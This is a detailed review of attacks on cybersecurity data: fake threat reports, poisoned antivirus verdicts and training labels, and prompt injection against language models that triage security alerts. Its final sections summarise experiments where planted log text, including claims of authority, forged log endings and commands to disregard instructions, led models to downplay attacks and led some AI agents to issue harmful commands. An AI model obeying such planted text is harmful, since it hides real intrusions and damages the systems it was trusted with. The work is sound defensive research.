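Attackers can also publish so many plausible fake reports that analysts either cannot find the real ones or stop trusting the system that delivers them. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, compare this to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a website with requests.

They tested part of the argument on stored data, targeting a 2020 neural network that reads tweets and keeps the ones about security. From 11,074 genuine security tweets, they produced three kinds of material and counted how much of it the network kept.

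| Material | Items | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text unrelated to security that imitates the style of security news | 9,734 | 9,402 | 97% |
| Genuine security tweets in other words | 110,740 | 97,865 | 88% |
| Genuine security tweets with names, products or flaws swapped | 23,547 | 19,266 | 82% |

General-purpose models did somewhat better as filters. ChatGPT-4o let through 75% of the first kind and GPT-5-mini 68%.

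The network kept about 126,500 planted items, more than 11 for every genuine tweet. Even if it also kept all the genuine ones, only about one in 12 of the items that reached an analyst would be genuine. This inflation makes it plausible that planted items would crowd out real warnings. But Shafee and colleagues did not show the mixture to analysts or count the real warnings they missed, so the central claim, that flooding buries real intelligence, is still untested. More than three-quarters of the planted items that got through were rewordings of genuine tweets. These repeat real warnings, and software that groups similar posts could merge many of them.

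The same researchers did measure suppression in another experiment, which simulated retraining. They assumed that analysts had confirmed the 9,402 imitations as real security news, and added them to the network's training data over seven rounds. By the last round, the number of genuine security tweets the network missed had risen from 734 to 5,537, and its recall had fallen from 93% to 49%.

The effect is large, but it depends on the generous assumption that real analysts would approve the imitations. The three analysts who approved them knew that they were fake and judged only whether they looked like security text. Real analysts would check whether the content was true and might have rejected most of them. The attack also needed many imitations. Recall was still 90% after 4,500, and by the end nearly half of the examples labeled as security news were false. The drop in recall is also surprising,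 since training a filter on irrelevant text labeled "relevant" would normally make it keep more. Shafee and colleagues attribute the missed tweets to a shift in the line that the network draws between the two classes, but they did not test that explanation.

### Hoaxes, bait and careless reports

Most known deceptions outside the laboratory have exaggerated threats, and the usual motive is probably money. Shafee and colleagues describe scammers who repeatedly announce large data breaches and offer supposedly stolen data that turns out to be invented or old. News sites and threat feeds sometimes repeat the claim before anyone checks it, and defenders then spend time on a breach that never happened. One of their examples is the car rental company Europcar, which denied in January 2024 that anyone had stolen the data of 50 million customers and said the data on offer was fake.

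Other fakes are bait for security researchers. In January 2021 Google reported that government-backed hackers had set up false accounts and a blog about software exploits to approach researchers and break into their computers. Ranade and colleagues instead present this as an attempt to draw researchers away from credible sources. Fake exploit code can also be bait. Park and colleagues cite earlier research that found misleading and outright malicious code among the public exploits on GitHub. Such code can also affect rankings by accident, since a program that only checks whether an exploit exists may count one that does not work. This apparently happened with the empty repository in the EPSS experiment.

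Many false reports are unintentional. For example, a person with little experience can ask a language model to look for flaws and submit the result without checking it. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of the problem, explains why these reports are hard to filter out. Good writing used to be a sign of careful work, but careless and malicious authors can now both produce reports that follow every convention. Software projects also fix many flaws without announcing them, so if a language model presents one of these flaws as a new discovery, there may be no public record to contradict it.

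The choice of defense depends partly on whether reports are careless or deliberately false. Careless reports are numerous and have no particular target, so they mostly lengthen the queue and cause confusion. Requiring a working demonstration would stop many of them. A deliberate fake may concern a single flaw or address, and its author will have considered what the reader can check. Both kinds take analysts' time away from real threats.

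There is little evidence of deliberate poisoning. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023), a survey, calls such attacks "notably prevalent and disruptive" in this field, but its examples are demonstrations by researchers, including the GPT-2 experiment and a test with altered malware samples. Shafee and colleagues write that confirmed cases rarely become public. Organizations have little reason to announce that they acted on a fake report, and they may never learn that poisoned data led them to ignore a real threat.

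### Judging reports by their source

Three years before the GPT-2 experiment, researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, where Ranade and colleagues also worked, proposed giving every post a reputation score before a threat intelligence system used it. In *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*, Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018) considered attackers who invent a flaw to divert defenders, describe a real flaw wrongly, or deny that a real flaw exists. They called the denials "negative" intelligence and warned that these would lower a system's confidence in a true report.

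Researchers collected 14,500 posts from security forums on Reddit and had graduate students judge the credibility of 2,000 of them. After discarding posts on which the students disagreed, they had 953 credible posts and 253 non-credible ones. Their classifier combined the wording of each post with facts about it and its author, such as the post's length and age, the reputation of any website it linked to, and how much approval the author had earned from other users.

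In a test with about equal numbers of credible and non-credible posts, the system was right 71.5% of the time. It let through 26% of the non-credible posts and rejected 31% of the credible ones. If it filtered 1,000 posts in the proportions that the students found, about 790 credible and 210 not, it would pass roughly 550 of the credible posts and 55 of the others. The share of credible posts would rise from 79% to 91%, but the filter would itself suppress about 240 credible posts.

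The test also contained no planted fake posts. The non-credible posts were ordinary ones that the students did not trust, so the results do not show how the classifier would handle an attacker who tried to look trustworthy. It also favored older posts, but the main reason for reading forums is to get early warnings.

Another approach is to check what a report says. *KGV* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) combines a language model with a knowledge graph to assess whether threat reports are credible, and improved on earlier fact-checking methods by 5.7% on a combined measure of precision and recall. *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Janku, Xiao and Caris) proposes a tool that uses language models to check whether reported threats are authentic. Such checks need other information to compare a report with, and there may be none yet for a new threat.

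### How AuthRank assigns credibility

*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that new threat information is hard to verify and attackers can copy the style of genuine reports. It cites *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that people cannot distinguish generated threat reports from real ones, whatever their background. AuthRank therefore scores a document by how it relates to other documents, adapting PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them.

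Threat reports rarely cite each other, so AuthRank infers the links between them. A language model compares pairs of documents on similar subjects and rates from 0 to 1 how much the later one continues the earlier one. That rating becomes the strength of a link from the later document to the earlier one. A document that contradicts an earlier one should get a low rating and give it little or no support.

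Credibility then passes along the links. Every document receives a small basic amount, and each document also passes on 85% of its own score to the documents it links to, divided according to the strength of the links. The score of document *d* is

score(*d*) = 0.15/*n* + 0.85 × (the shares that *d* receives from documents linking to it),

where *n* is the number of documents. In a collection of 300, the basic amount is 0.0005. A document that no other document supports stays there. If one such document links to *d* and to nothing else, *d* rises to about 0.0009. Support from a document with a high score of its own is worth more.

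Once a document passes a set age, AuthRank then lowers its score by 1% of the original value per month, so that old reports do not dominate. It also adds the average score of the author's earlier documents, so a new report from an established author starts higher. Finally, it rescales all scores to between 0 and 1.

When an analyst asks a question, the system retrieves twice as many passages as it needs, based on similarity to the question. It keeps the half with the highest AuthRank scores and tells the language model to give them more weight. The researchers rejected a design in which documents could lower each other's scores, because attackers could have used it to push down legitimate reports.

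### What AuthRank got right and wrong

AuthRank raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 percentage points in most cases on a standard set of general questions with one to five false documents each. The tests on threat intelligence were much smaller. Jia and colleagues collected about 300 excerpts from security companies, news sites and Wikipedia, wrote five questions about four well-known hacking groups, and planted ten false passages for each question.

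| Question | True answer | Planted answer | Best true source's score | Best fake's score | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is Cozy Bear linked to? | Russia | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct |
| What kind of organization is Fancy Bear? | State-sponsored | Independent company | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct |
| Whom does Lazarus Group attack? | Finance and cryptocurrency | Education and open-source software | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct |
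| What is Scattered Spider's purpose? | Crime | Security testing for companies | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| What does "Scattered Spider" mean? | A criminal group | A desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct |

Some of the planted answers, such as the one that described a criminal group as security testers, would have suppressed a real threat if the system had accepted them. The false country given for Cozy Bear would only have caused confusion. Jia and colleagues did not report how the model answered these five questions without AuthRank. The groups are famous, so a language model might have rejected some of the fakes from its own knowledge, as Claude did with Log4Shell.

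The question went unanswered because of a limit in AuthRank, which reorders only the passages that the first search finds. That search considers similarity alone, and here it returned only the ten planted passages, so AuthRank had no true source to move up. The system avoided a false answer, but the fakes had crowded out the true passages, which never reached the model. One question is not enough to tell how often this would happen.

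The clearest test of suppression used a fictional blog post claiming that an internet domain was harmless. In the scenario, the attacker planned to use the domain later to spread malware. Without AuthRank, this one post was enough for the system to call the domain benign. With AuthRank, the post scored 0.05, and the system replied that it did not know because no authoritative source had discussed the domain. An analyst who received that answer would still have a reason to investigate.

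AuthRank treats an honest newcomer the same way it treated the attacker in that test. If an unknown researcher publishes the first warning about a malicious domain, the warning scores low because the researcher has no earlier documents to draw on and nothing else in the collection supports it yet. The system will then probably reply that it does not know. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, which is greatest for first reports of new threats, but they did not measure how often AuthRank gives low scores to honest ones. They also assumed that the attacker did not know about the scoring and did not try to fake authors or support from other documents.

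The harm from ignoring an unknown source depends on what the source claims. Ignoring a stranger's assurance that a domain is safe does little harm, because the alert stays open. Ignoring a stranger's warning could mean missing an attack. A system could therefore require strong sources before it lowers a threat's priority and accept weaker ones as a reason to look more closely. Gordeychik's rules work in a similar way, letting public attention raise a flaw only to a middle level and never lower it. AuthRank uses one score for both kinds of claim.

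## Shared malware verdicts and the poisoning of antivirus data

A wrong antivirus verdict can appear to have dozens of companies behind it, whereas a false threat report usually has one author, because antivirus companies exchange suspicious files, license one another's technology and sometimes copy one another's verdicts. Researchers then use the combined verdicts as labels for training malware detectors. In the documented incidents, planted errors mostly made harmless files look malicious, a form of inflation. Researchers have since found in laboratory tests that such errors can also make a detector miss real malware.

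### How one verdict spreads

VirusTotal, which Google owns, checks each uploaded file with more than 70 antivirus engines, the parts of antivirus products that detect malicious files. It stores the file, displays every engine's verdict and shares the data with security companies. According to *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a post on WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the antivirus company ESET, VirusTotal also sends a file to companies whose engines may have missed it. Antivirus laboratories were already receiving tens of thousands of files a day in 2010, far more than their analysts could examine by hand, so seeing competitors' verdicts saved them a lot of work.

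*MH-1M* (2025), which describes a large set of Android apps, explains that VirusTotal reports how many antivirus engines flag a file, such as 34 of 72, and users decide how many detections are enough to call it malicious. People who build training data also choose their own thresholds. *EMBER2024* (2025), a set of labeled files, counts a file as malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flag it, and as harmless if none flags it in a new scan at least 30 days after the first upload.

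Agreement between antivirus products is weaker evidence when the products are related. *MalDICT* (2023) lists 11 products that use Bitdefender's engine to varying degrees. If that engine wrongly flags a file, five of those products may repeat the mistake, which would be enough to mislabel the file under a rule that calls a file malicious when five products flag it. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that identifies a file's malware type, therefore counts related products as a single vote.

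This correction works only for known relationships, and companies do not announce that they copy verdicts. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes earlier research that rescanned 14,000 malware samples daily for over a year. The researchers tracked which engines changed their verdicts to match others and concluded that copying was widespread. Engines also agree when a file really is malicious, so agreement alone does not show which engines copied.

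A detector trained with a wrong verdict as a label may misjudge similar files that no company has examined. If that detector's verdicts feed into VirusTotal, they add to the count that the next group of developers will use.

### Kaspersky's ten harmless files

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky tested how far a false verdict would spread, an idea that came from a German computer magazine. The magazine had created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to flag it as malicious and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged the file, according to *On the way to better testing*, a post by Kaspersky analyst Magnus Kalkuhl on the company's research blog, Securelist.

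Kaspersky repeated the test with 20 clean files and added a false detection for ten of them. It uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times over the next few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging all ten of the files that Kaspersky had falsely flagged. Kalkuhl presented the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010 and gave them the files so they could check the results themselves.

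Fourteen was the maximum. ESET, which had not flagged any of the files, pointed out that several companies had flagged only one or two of them, and that at least one company's online scanner had marked them as suspicious but not malicious. Kalkuhl acknowledged that some detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, general rules that flag files with unusual traits. The ten files without a false detection could have shown how often that happened, but Kalkuhl did not report how many companies flagged them.

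The false verdict may also have spread to other files. WeLiveSecurity cites the journalist Larry Seltzer, who found that at least two products later flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler and settings. (A compiler turns a programmer's code into a file that runs.) ESET suspected that some companies had written a rule against files from that compiler. If so, a mistake that began as copied verdicts on ten files had become a rule that could flag software from anyone who used the compiler.

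Kalkuhl blamed product tests for the copying. Magazines wanted tests with hundreds of thousands of files. Testers could not check them all individually, so they treated many files as malicious because other scanners flagged them. A company that correctly left a harmless file alone then got a worse result than one that copied its competitors. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Kalkuhl and ESET's David Harley agreed that testers should use fewer files and check them properly. They added that VirusTotal's operator had never endorsed using the service to confirm that a file was malicious.

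Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it had sent two slightly modified clean files to testing laboratories and had stated that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files almost immediately, and half of the products flagged them a week later, although Dr.Web never did. The first seven detections may have been independent mistakes, but the later increase suggests copying. The only evidence is Sharov's recollection of a test with two files.

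Both companies changed verdicts in live products, but the files were useless, so the false alarms were unlikely to disrupt customers' work.

### Doctored files and an unproven accusation

In the years after Kaspersky's test, unknown people did the same thing with software that customers needed. The main account is an August 2015 Reuters story, carried by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals: Ex-employees*. In March 2013, many Microsoft customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's malware research, took about six hours to find the cause. Someone had added malicious code to a copy of the legitimate file. Microsoft had flagged the copy, and its program then treated the very similar original as dangerous too.

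Batchelder's staff later found thousands of legitimate files doctored in the same way. AVG had received waves of such files about four times a year for roughly four years, the last in early 2013. Avast found doctored network drivers, the software that lets a computer use its network hardware. Kaspersky said it had been a victim in November 2012, when it wrongly flagged files from China's Tencent, Russia's Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam.

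Two anonymous former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had secretly run a campaign of this kind. They said it had targeted Microsoft, AVG, Avast and other rivals on and off for more than ten years, most heavily between 2009 and 2013, partly to punish companies that copied its work. They declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the altered printer software.

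Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign. It said that leading antivirus companies had met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare what they knew about the 2012 incidents, and that it was still unclear who was responsible. Sharov was not convinced that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked its rivals. Before the accusations became public, Avast's chief operating officer, Ondrej Vlcek, had suspected that malware writers were amusing themselves at the industry's expense. Batchelder had told the team at Microsoft not to look for the culprit.

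The false alarms are much better documented than their source, because staff at several competing companies described them on the record. They are the clearest known case of outsiders manipulating malware verdicts in products that customers were using. The total damage is unknown. Antivirus products also produce false alarms for ordinary reasons, and companies caught many of these incidents after they had affected a small number of customers.

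### Ransomware that would not run

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, lists a 2020 case called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family (a group of closely related malicious programs). Many samples had arrived on a sharing platform within a short time. They had the same recorded build time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had used an automatic tool to produce variants of one original file. Some variants did not run but were still labeled as part of the family. MITRE lists the person responsible as unknown.

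An early version of the entry, preserved in Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, goes further and says that several vendors assigned the files to the family even though most would not run, and that the files poisoned the data that machine learning models use to recognize that family. The current ATLAS description omits the claim about poisoned data. Neither version names the ransomware family, gives the number of files or compares a model's performance before and after. AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, also lists the case, but it copies MITRE's text and adds no evidence.

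The case is therefore good evidence that somebody flooded a live platform with misleading samples, but weak evidence that a model learned something false from them. A program that cannot run is harmless, so calling it ransomware exaggerates the threat. These labels also made the ransomware family look more active than it was, which could lead defenders who follow such trends to spend time on it that they should have spent on another threat. McAfee's researchers spent time on it before they found the explanation.

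### How false alarms lead to missed malware

Flagging a harmless file as malware wastes investigators' time and can also erode trust in the antivirus program. If the program keeps quarantining software that people need, staff may start to dismiss its warnings or exempt whole folders from scanning, which can let real malware through. Nobody measured this loss of trust in the incidents of 2012 and 2013. A similar effect is easier to measure in trained detectors, and Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) did so with Android apps in *Trust Under Siege*.

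The researchers first checked whether they could obtain false labels from the real VirusTotal. They altered 160 harmless apps to contain traces of known malware but remain harmless, and uploaded them with a note that they were for research. Engines flagged all 160, with an average of 13 of the 62 engines flagging each one. As a control, the researchers uploaded 20,284 harmless apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without adding the traces, and no engine flagged any of them. The engines had therefore flagged the altered apps because of the traces, whether or not the apps could do harm. VirusTotal deleted the 160 files at the researchers' request.

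The rest of the experiment was a simulation. Lan and colleagues trained detectors on about 33,000 apps, half of them malicious, and changed the labels of some harmless apps to "malicious" to imitate false verdicts that an attacker had obtained from VirusTotal. The table shows how much real malware three of the detectors found when they raised false alarms on 1% of harmless apps.

| Detector | No false labels | 1% of training apps (328) | 5% (1,643) | 20% (6,575) |
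|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 92.4% | 91.4% | 86.5% | 57.3% |
| Boosted trees | 96.5% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 91.3% |
| Neural network | 90.3% | 88.3% | 77.7% | 46.7% |

The false labels only mark harmless apps as malicious, but they cause detectors to miss more malware. A detector gives each app a score and flags the apps above a cutoff. Training on the mislabeled apps makes it score other harmless apps higher too. To keep false alarms at 1%, the developers have to raise the cutoff, and some real malware then falls below it.

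The size of the effect depends heavily on the type of model. Boosted trees, which EPSS also uses, lost only about five percentage points with the largest number of false labels. The neural network was far more vulnerable, particularly when the researchers allowed false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless apps. In that test, false labels on 1% of the training apps cut its detection rate from 55% to 43%, though results varied widely between runs. An attacker would also need many uploads to affect a large dataset, since 5% of a million files is 50,000.

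Making a detector flag one particular harmless app took far less poisoned data. Five altered copies of TikTok labeled as malware, 0.015% of the training set, could make all three types of detector misjudge the genuine app at the 1% setting, while hardly changing their overall performance. This attack was also simulated. It would be more useful for harming a competitor's reputation than for hiding malware, unless an attacker used it on many popular apps at once to crowd out real alerts.

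### Poisoned samples that pass as harmless

The StingRay attack rarely hid its target from the Twitter-based exploit predictor, but it did better against a malware detector. To hide a malicious app, the attacker adds some of that app's traits to harmless apps in the training data. Success would directly suppress the threat, but it depends on the altered apps keeping their harmless labels.

Suciu and colleagues rebuilt Drebin, an Android malware detector trained on 123,453 apps. Drebin's developers had labeled an app malicious if at least two of ten VirusTotal engines flagged it. Half of the 1,717 attacks by a fully informed attacker succeeded. The successful attacks used 77 altered apps on average, about 0.1% of the training set, and left the detector's overall performance almost unchanged. Most of the failed attacks reached the researchers' limit of 425 altered apps. When the attacker had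 only a tenth of the training data, 69% of attacks worked on the attacker's own practice copy of the detector, but only 27% worked on the target.

The researchers then tested the labels on VirusTotal itself with 19,632 altered apps. The engines flagged the original versions of 7,785 of them as malicious, although these were labeled harmless in the older Drebin data. Of the remaining 11,847 apps, whose originals were rated harmless, 10,536 (89%) kept that verdict after the alteration.

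The 89% means that an attacker could get most of the altered apps into a training set with the label the attack needs, not that the attack succeeds 89% of the time. These apps came from the version of the attack with limited leverage, which hid its target only 32% of the time. The simulation also labeled every altered app harmless. In practice, the 11% that engines flagged would work against the attacker by teaching the detector that the added traits are a sign of malware.

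Removing the poison afterward was hard. Of the 97 successful attacks on which the researchers could test defenses, RONI undid none and its target-aware variant undid 15%. The micromodels defense rejected the whole training set. None of the documented incidents involving shared antivirus data pushed verdicts in the same direction as StingRay, but an attack that changes so little would be hard to notice.

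The 7,785 apps with outdated labels suggest a simpler way to mislead a detector, which is for malware to avoid notice until after the training labels are recorded. Suciu and colleagues think that antivirus products probably began to detect these apps after Drebin's developers had recorded the labels. If so, a detector trained on the old labels learned from real malware marked "harmless", even though nobody had planted it. Attacks that exploitation sensors miss can mislead models in the same way.

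### Fewer copied verdicts

Companies stopped accepting one another's verdicts so readily after 2013. Batchelder attributed the problem to the industry's systems, which "were based on trust". Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that false alarms had become much less of a problem, partly because companies were spending more on preventing them. AVG built filters for the doctored files and improved its engine, after which the waves stopped. Kaspersky said it had also improved its defenses.

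The industry also began to share data about clean files. Virus Bulletin's *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (2015) describes an exchange that helps companies avoid flagging these files, and a VirusTotal project to correct false alarms about large software makers' files. These efforts protect well-known programs best, since a small developer's new program is less likely to be on a list of clean files.

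Product tests now give companies a reason not to copy each other's verdicts blindly. AV-Comparatives' *The problem with false alarms* says that the testing organization has included clean files in its public tests since August 2008, so that products cannot reach high detection rates by flagging too much. Kaspersky's later experiment suggests that such tests were not enough by themselves.

### Labels in 2025 and 2026

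Researchers still depend on pooled verdicts, and recent checks have found many errors in them. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AndroTruth*, collected 8,172 malicious Android apps whose malware families analysts had identified in published reports. They compared the analysts' family names with those that two automatic tools derived from antivirus verdicts. For 25% of the apps that both tools had labeled, the tools agreed with each other but contradicted the analysts.

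Detectors trained on the analysts' labels named the right family more than 96% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 60% when the detectors were trained on antivirus labels and graded against the analysts' labels. Some of the errors may be different names for the same group, so the detectors may tell threats apart more accurately than that. But a wrong name can still change an alert's place in the queue, for example if a program that steals banking passwords is labeled as a family that only shows advertisements.

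The more dangerous error is to label malware as harmless. No engine on VirusTotal had flagged certain samples of the Gigabud malware family, so a rule that treats unflagged files as harmless would accept them. Virus Bulletin's *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (2018) had already listed the belief that an undetected file is safe as a common misunderstanding of the service. EMBER2024's 30-day wait gives engines time to detect new malware, but it does not help with malware that they continue to miss.

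*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined datasets that researchers use to train malware detectors on images of program data. One dataset, MaleX, takes its 100 malware family names from one antivirus company, Avast. It lists five families twice under slightly different names, and 19 programs as both malware and harmless.

Analysts' reports provide better labels, but they are slow and scarce. Bai and colleagues found that only 11% of their samples appeared in a public report within 30 days of reaching VirusTotal, and 28% took more than a year. Analysts also disagree occasionally, and the researchers discarded four samples because they could not determine the correct family. A detector that relied on expert labels would get them months late for most new malware.

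More services have started to use VirusTotal's verdicts. VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would appear next to files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) reports that the results now include assessments from AI tools, such as one that examines add-ons for a popular code editor. VirusTotal (2026) also describes a plugin for an AI agent that inserts recent verdicts into the text the agent's model reads. A wrong verdict could then influence the agent's actions before any person has looked at the file.

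## Language models that triage alerts written partly by attackers

A security operations center is the team that monitors an organization's systems and handles its alerts. Language models now do some of the team's reading, including text written by the people under investigation. An intruder can therefore try to lower an alert's rank by addressing the model directly in that text, without having to mislead a threat feed or an antivirus engine.

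### Labels, summaries and recommendations

Pandey and Bhujang (2026) describe the usual design in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. Software fetches a batch of log entries or alerts, adds them to the model's input and asks for a label, a summary or a recommendation. A label such as "harmless" or "malicious" can immediately move the alert in the queue. An analyst may use a summary to decide whether to open the original records. A recommendation proposes the next step, which can be to do nothing.

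Some systems divide the work among several agents. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), one agent proposes a verdict, a second looks for weaknesses in it and a third decides. In one example, the same account had seven successful mail logins within three minutes. The first agent was 95% confident that this was an attack because the timing looked automated. The second objected that the records contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same traces. The third correctly ruled the alert harmless. Nobody had planted anything in those logs, but the verdict depended on which of two plausible explanations the model accepted, and an attacker can try to supply one of them.

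### Who writes a log entry

When somebody attacks a website, the server records the time, its own reply and the network address that sent the request. It also records the requested page, the reported browser name, the contents of any form and any username tried, all of which the attacker chooses. A good log copies these exactly, because investigators need to know what the attacker sent.

Cloud services have the same problem with the names of stored files and parts of each request, according to Manivannan and Alharthi's *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026). They compared six earlier systems for analyzing logs, threat reports or incidents, and none treated the records as untrusted. They also point out that decoys make the problem worse, because an intruder who finds a decoy file store that accepts uploads can write messages there and expect a defender's software to read them.

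In a prompt injection attack, someone who controls part of a language model's input writes text there to divert the model from its assigned task. The attack is possible because the model receives the analyst's question and the log entry together as text, and cannot reliably separate instructions from evidence.

Unlike poisoning, prompt injection works without changing or retraining the model. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists it separately from the poisoning of live data.

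An attacker can lower an alert's priority by adding a sentence to a log claiming that nothing is wrong, because a language model's ranking depends partly on the claims in the text. The request that carries out the attack can also contain this sentence. By contrast, outsiders who add evidence about a flaw mostly raise its EPSS score.

### The Watchtower experiment

In May 2026 Pandey and Bhujang measured how often this works. They generated synthetic logs of attacks, such as attempts to break into databases, guess passwords and run commands on servers, and mixed them with harmless traffic. They assumed the attacker had no account on the system and knew only that a language model would read the logs somewhere. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

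The researchers added planted text to one attacker-controlled field in every malicious entry. It took four forms:

- direct commands to disregard earlier instructions
- false claims of authority, which seemed to come from the defender's own security staff
- forged structure, which imitated the end of the log entry and the start of a finished analysis
- commands made to look like encoded data.

They combined these with three tasks and four levels of defense, for a total of 48 conditions. Each condition used 200 log entries, 120 of them malicious. The first level had no defense and ran the fields together in the model's input. The second marked each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The fourth dropped the filter and limited the model's answer to a few fixed options.

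The table shows how often the two most effective forms succeeded. For labels, success meant that the model called a malicious entry harmless. For recommendations, it meant that the model advised taking no action or not escalating. For summaries, it meant that the model left out the attack, accepted the planted claim or wrongly concluded that nothing was wrong.

| Task | Planted text | No defense | Marked fields | Marked fields and filter | Marked fields and fixed answers |
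|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct commands never changed a label, with or without a defense, but they affected up to 15% of summaries and up to 9% of recommendations. Commands made to look like encoded data failed every time. Pandey and Bhujang suspect that the model had learned to resist the familiar wording of direct commands, which developers use in safety training.

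All 48 conditions included planted text, so the paper doesn't show how often the model would have made these mistakes anyway. The failed attacks provide a rough estimate. When the logs contained direct commands, the model labeled none of the malicious entries harmless, so its ordinary error rate on these logs was probably close to zero. A clumsy command might have made the model more suspicious than usual, in which case this estimate is too low, but that seems unlikely to account for much of the 68%.

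Across all tasks and forms of planted text, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time on average without a defense, 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages understate the danger because half of the attacks barely work, and a sensible attacker would not use them. The best attack for each task succeeded about 68% of the time on average with no defense, 43% with marked fields, 26% with the filter and 30% with fixed answers. The filter did slightly better than fixed answers against these attacks, but the gap is within the study's margin of error, which is seven to nine points for a typical result.

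### Why summaries fared worse than labels

A model that labels an alert only picks from a short list. To write a summary, it also has to decide which evidence matters, what to leave out and how to express doubt, and planted text can influence each of those decisions. Forged structure was especially effective because the model often mistook a fake ending for the real end of the log and read the text after it as a conclusion somebody had already reached.

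Differences in scoring explain little of the gap. A summary counted as a success if it merely softened the attack, while a label counted only if the model lowered it to "harmless". But labels that the model lowered only partway made up less than 8% in every condition, so counting them would still leave the success rate for labels far below the 96% for summaries.

The damage in summaries was also hard to see. By the researchers' count, none of the undefended summaries corrupted by forged structure gave an explicit "benign" label. The model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, so an analyst reading the summary would have no reason to open the log. A monitoring program that searched for unexpected "benign" verdicts would have missed nearly all of these summaries. The count may be a little too strict, because the one example the paper prints does describe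 the entry as classified as benign.

### Why fixed answers did not always help

Restricting the model to a few allowed answers prevents it from repeating the attacker's text or generating a false justification, but the planted text can still affect how it weighs the evidence. If the model treats a false claim of authority as true, it will choose the answer that labels the alert harmless.

For labels, fixed answers were worse than marked fields alone, with false claims of authority succeeding 33% of the time compared with 15%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forced choice tips doubtful cases toward "harmless" because the model cannot express uncertainty. They did not test this, and the paper describes the options inconsistently, once as three labels and once as a binary choice. A format that makes answers easier for software to process can also make them easier to manipulate. Fixed answers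 did improve summaries, but forged structure still corrupted 38% of them, because a model that misread the log then chose a reassuring template.

The experiment has other limits. It used only one model. Real logs also contain truncated and reformatted text, which could help or hinder the attacker. The result tables cover only the malicious entries, so they do not show whether the defenses caused more false alarms. The attacker also had only one attempt and could not adjust the text after seeing a result.

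Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program that used earlier research, rather than a language model, to predict the outcomes. It predicted that 92% of direct commands would succeed against undefended labeling, but none did. On average, its predictions were off by 22 to 30 percentage points, depending on the task. Results from older models, including the 68% and 96% figures, are therefore a poor guide to newer ones.

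### Agents that act on what the logs say

Two other studies used agents that could run commands. They tested harmful actions rather than alert ranking, but the planted text reached the model by the same route.

For *LogJack*, Shah placed 32 malicious messages and ten harmless ones in realistic cloud logs and error reports in April 2026, then asked AI agents to investigate. Each malicious message suggested a harmful command as the fix for a fault. Shah's software recorded the agents' commands without running them. When the agents had permission to fix problems, the rate at which they issued the planted command ranged from 0% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The rate was slightly above 50% for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Shah told the agents to report their findings and fix nothing, the rate was below 2% for every model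 except Llama, which still issued the command in 30% of trials.

Recognizing an attack did not always stop a model from issuing dangerous commands. Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the planted text in 72% of trials and never issued the planted command, but in 19% of trials it issued some other command that Shah classed as dangerous. It issued no dangerous commands on the harmless logs. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials even on harmless logs, so some of its 86% reflects a tendency to act on anything that reads like a repair note.

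Microsoft's separate filter detected only one of the 32 messages, and Google's detected none. Both caught the same text when Shah removed the surrounding log format, whose timestamps and service names had made the messages look routine.

LogJack does not show how often a model would close a real alert. An agent could refuse to run a command and still believe the false explanation that came with it, and Shah did not measure whether this happened.

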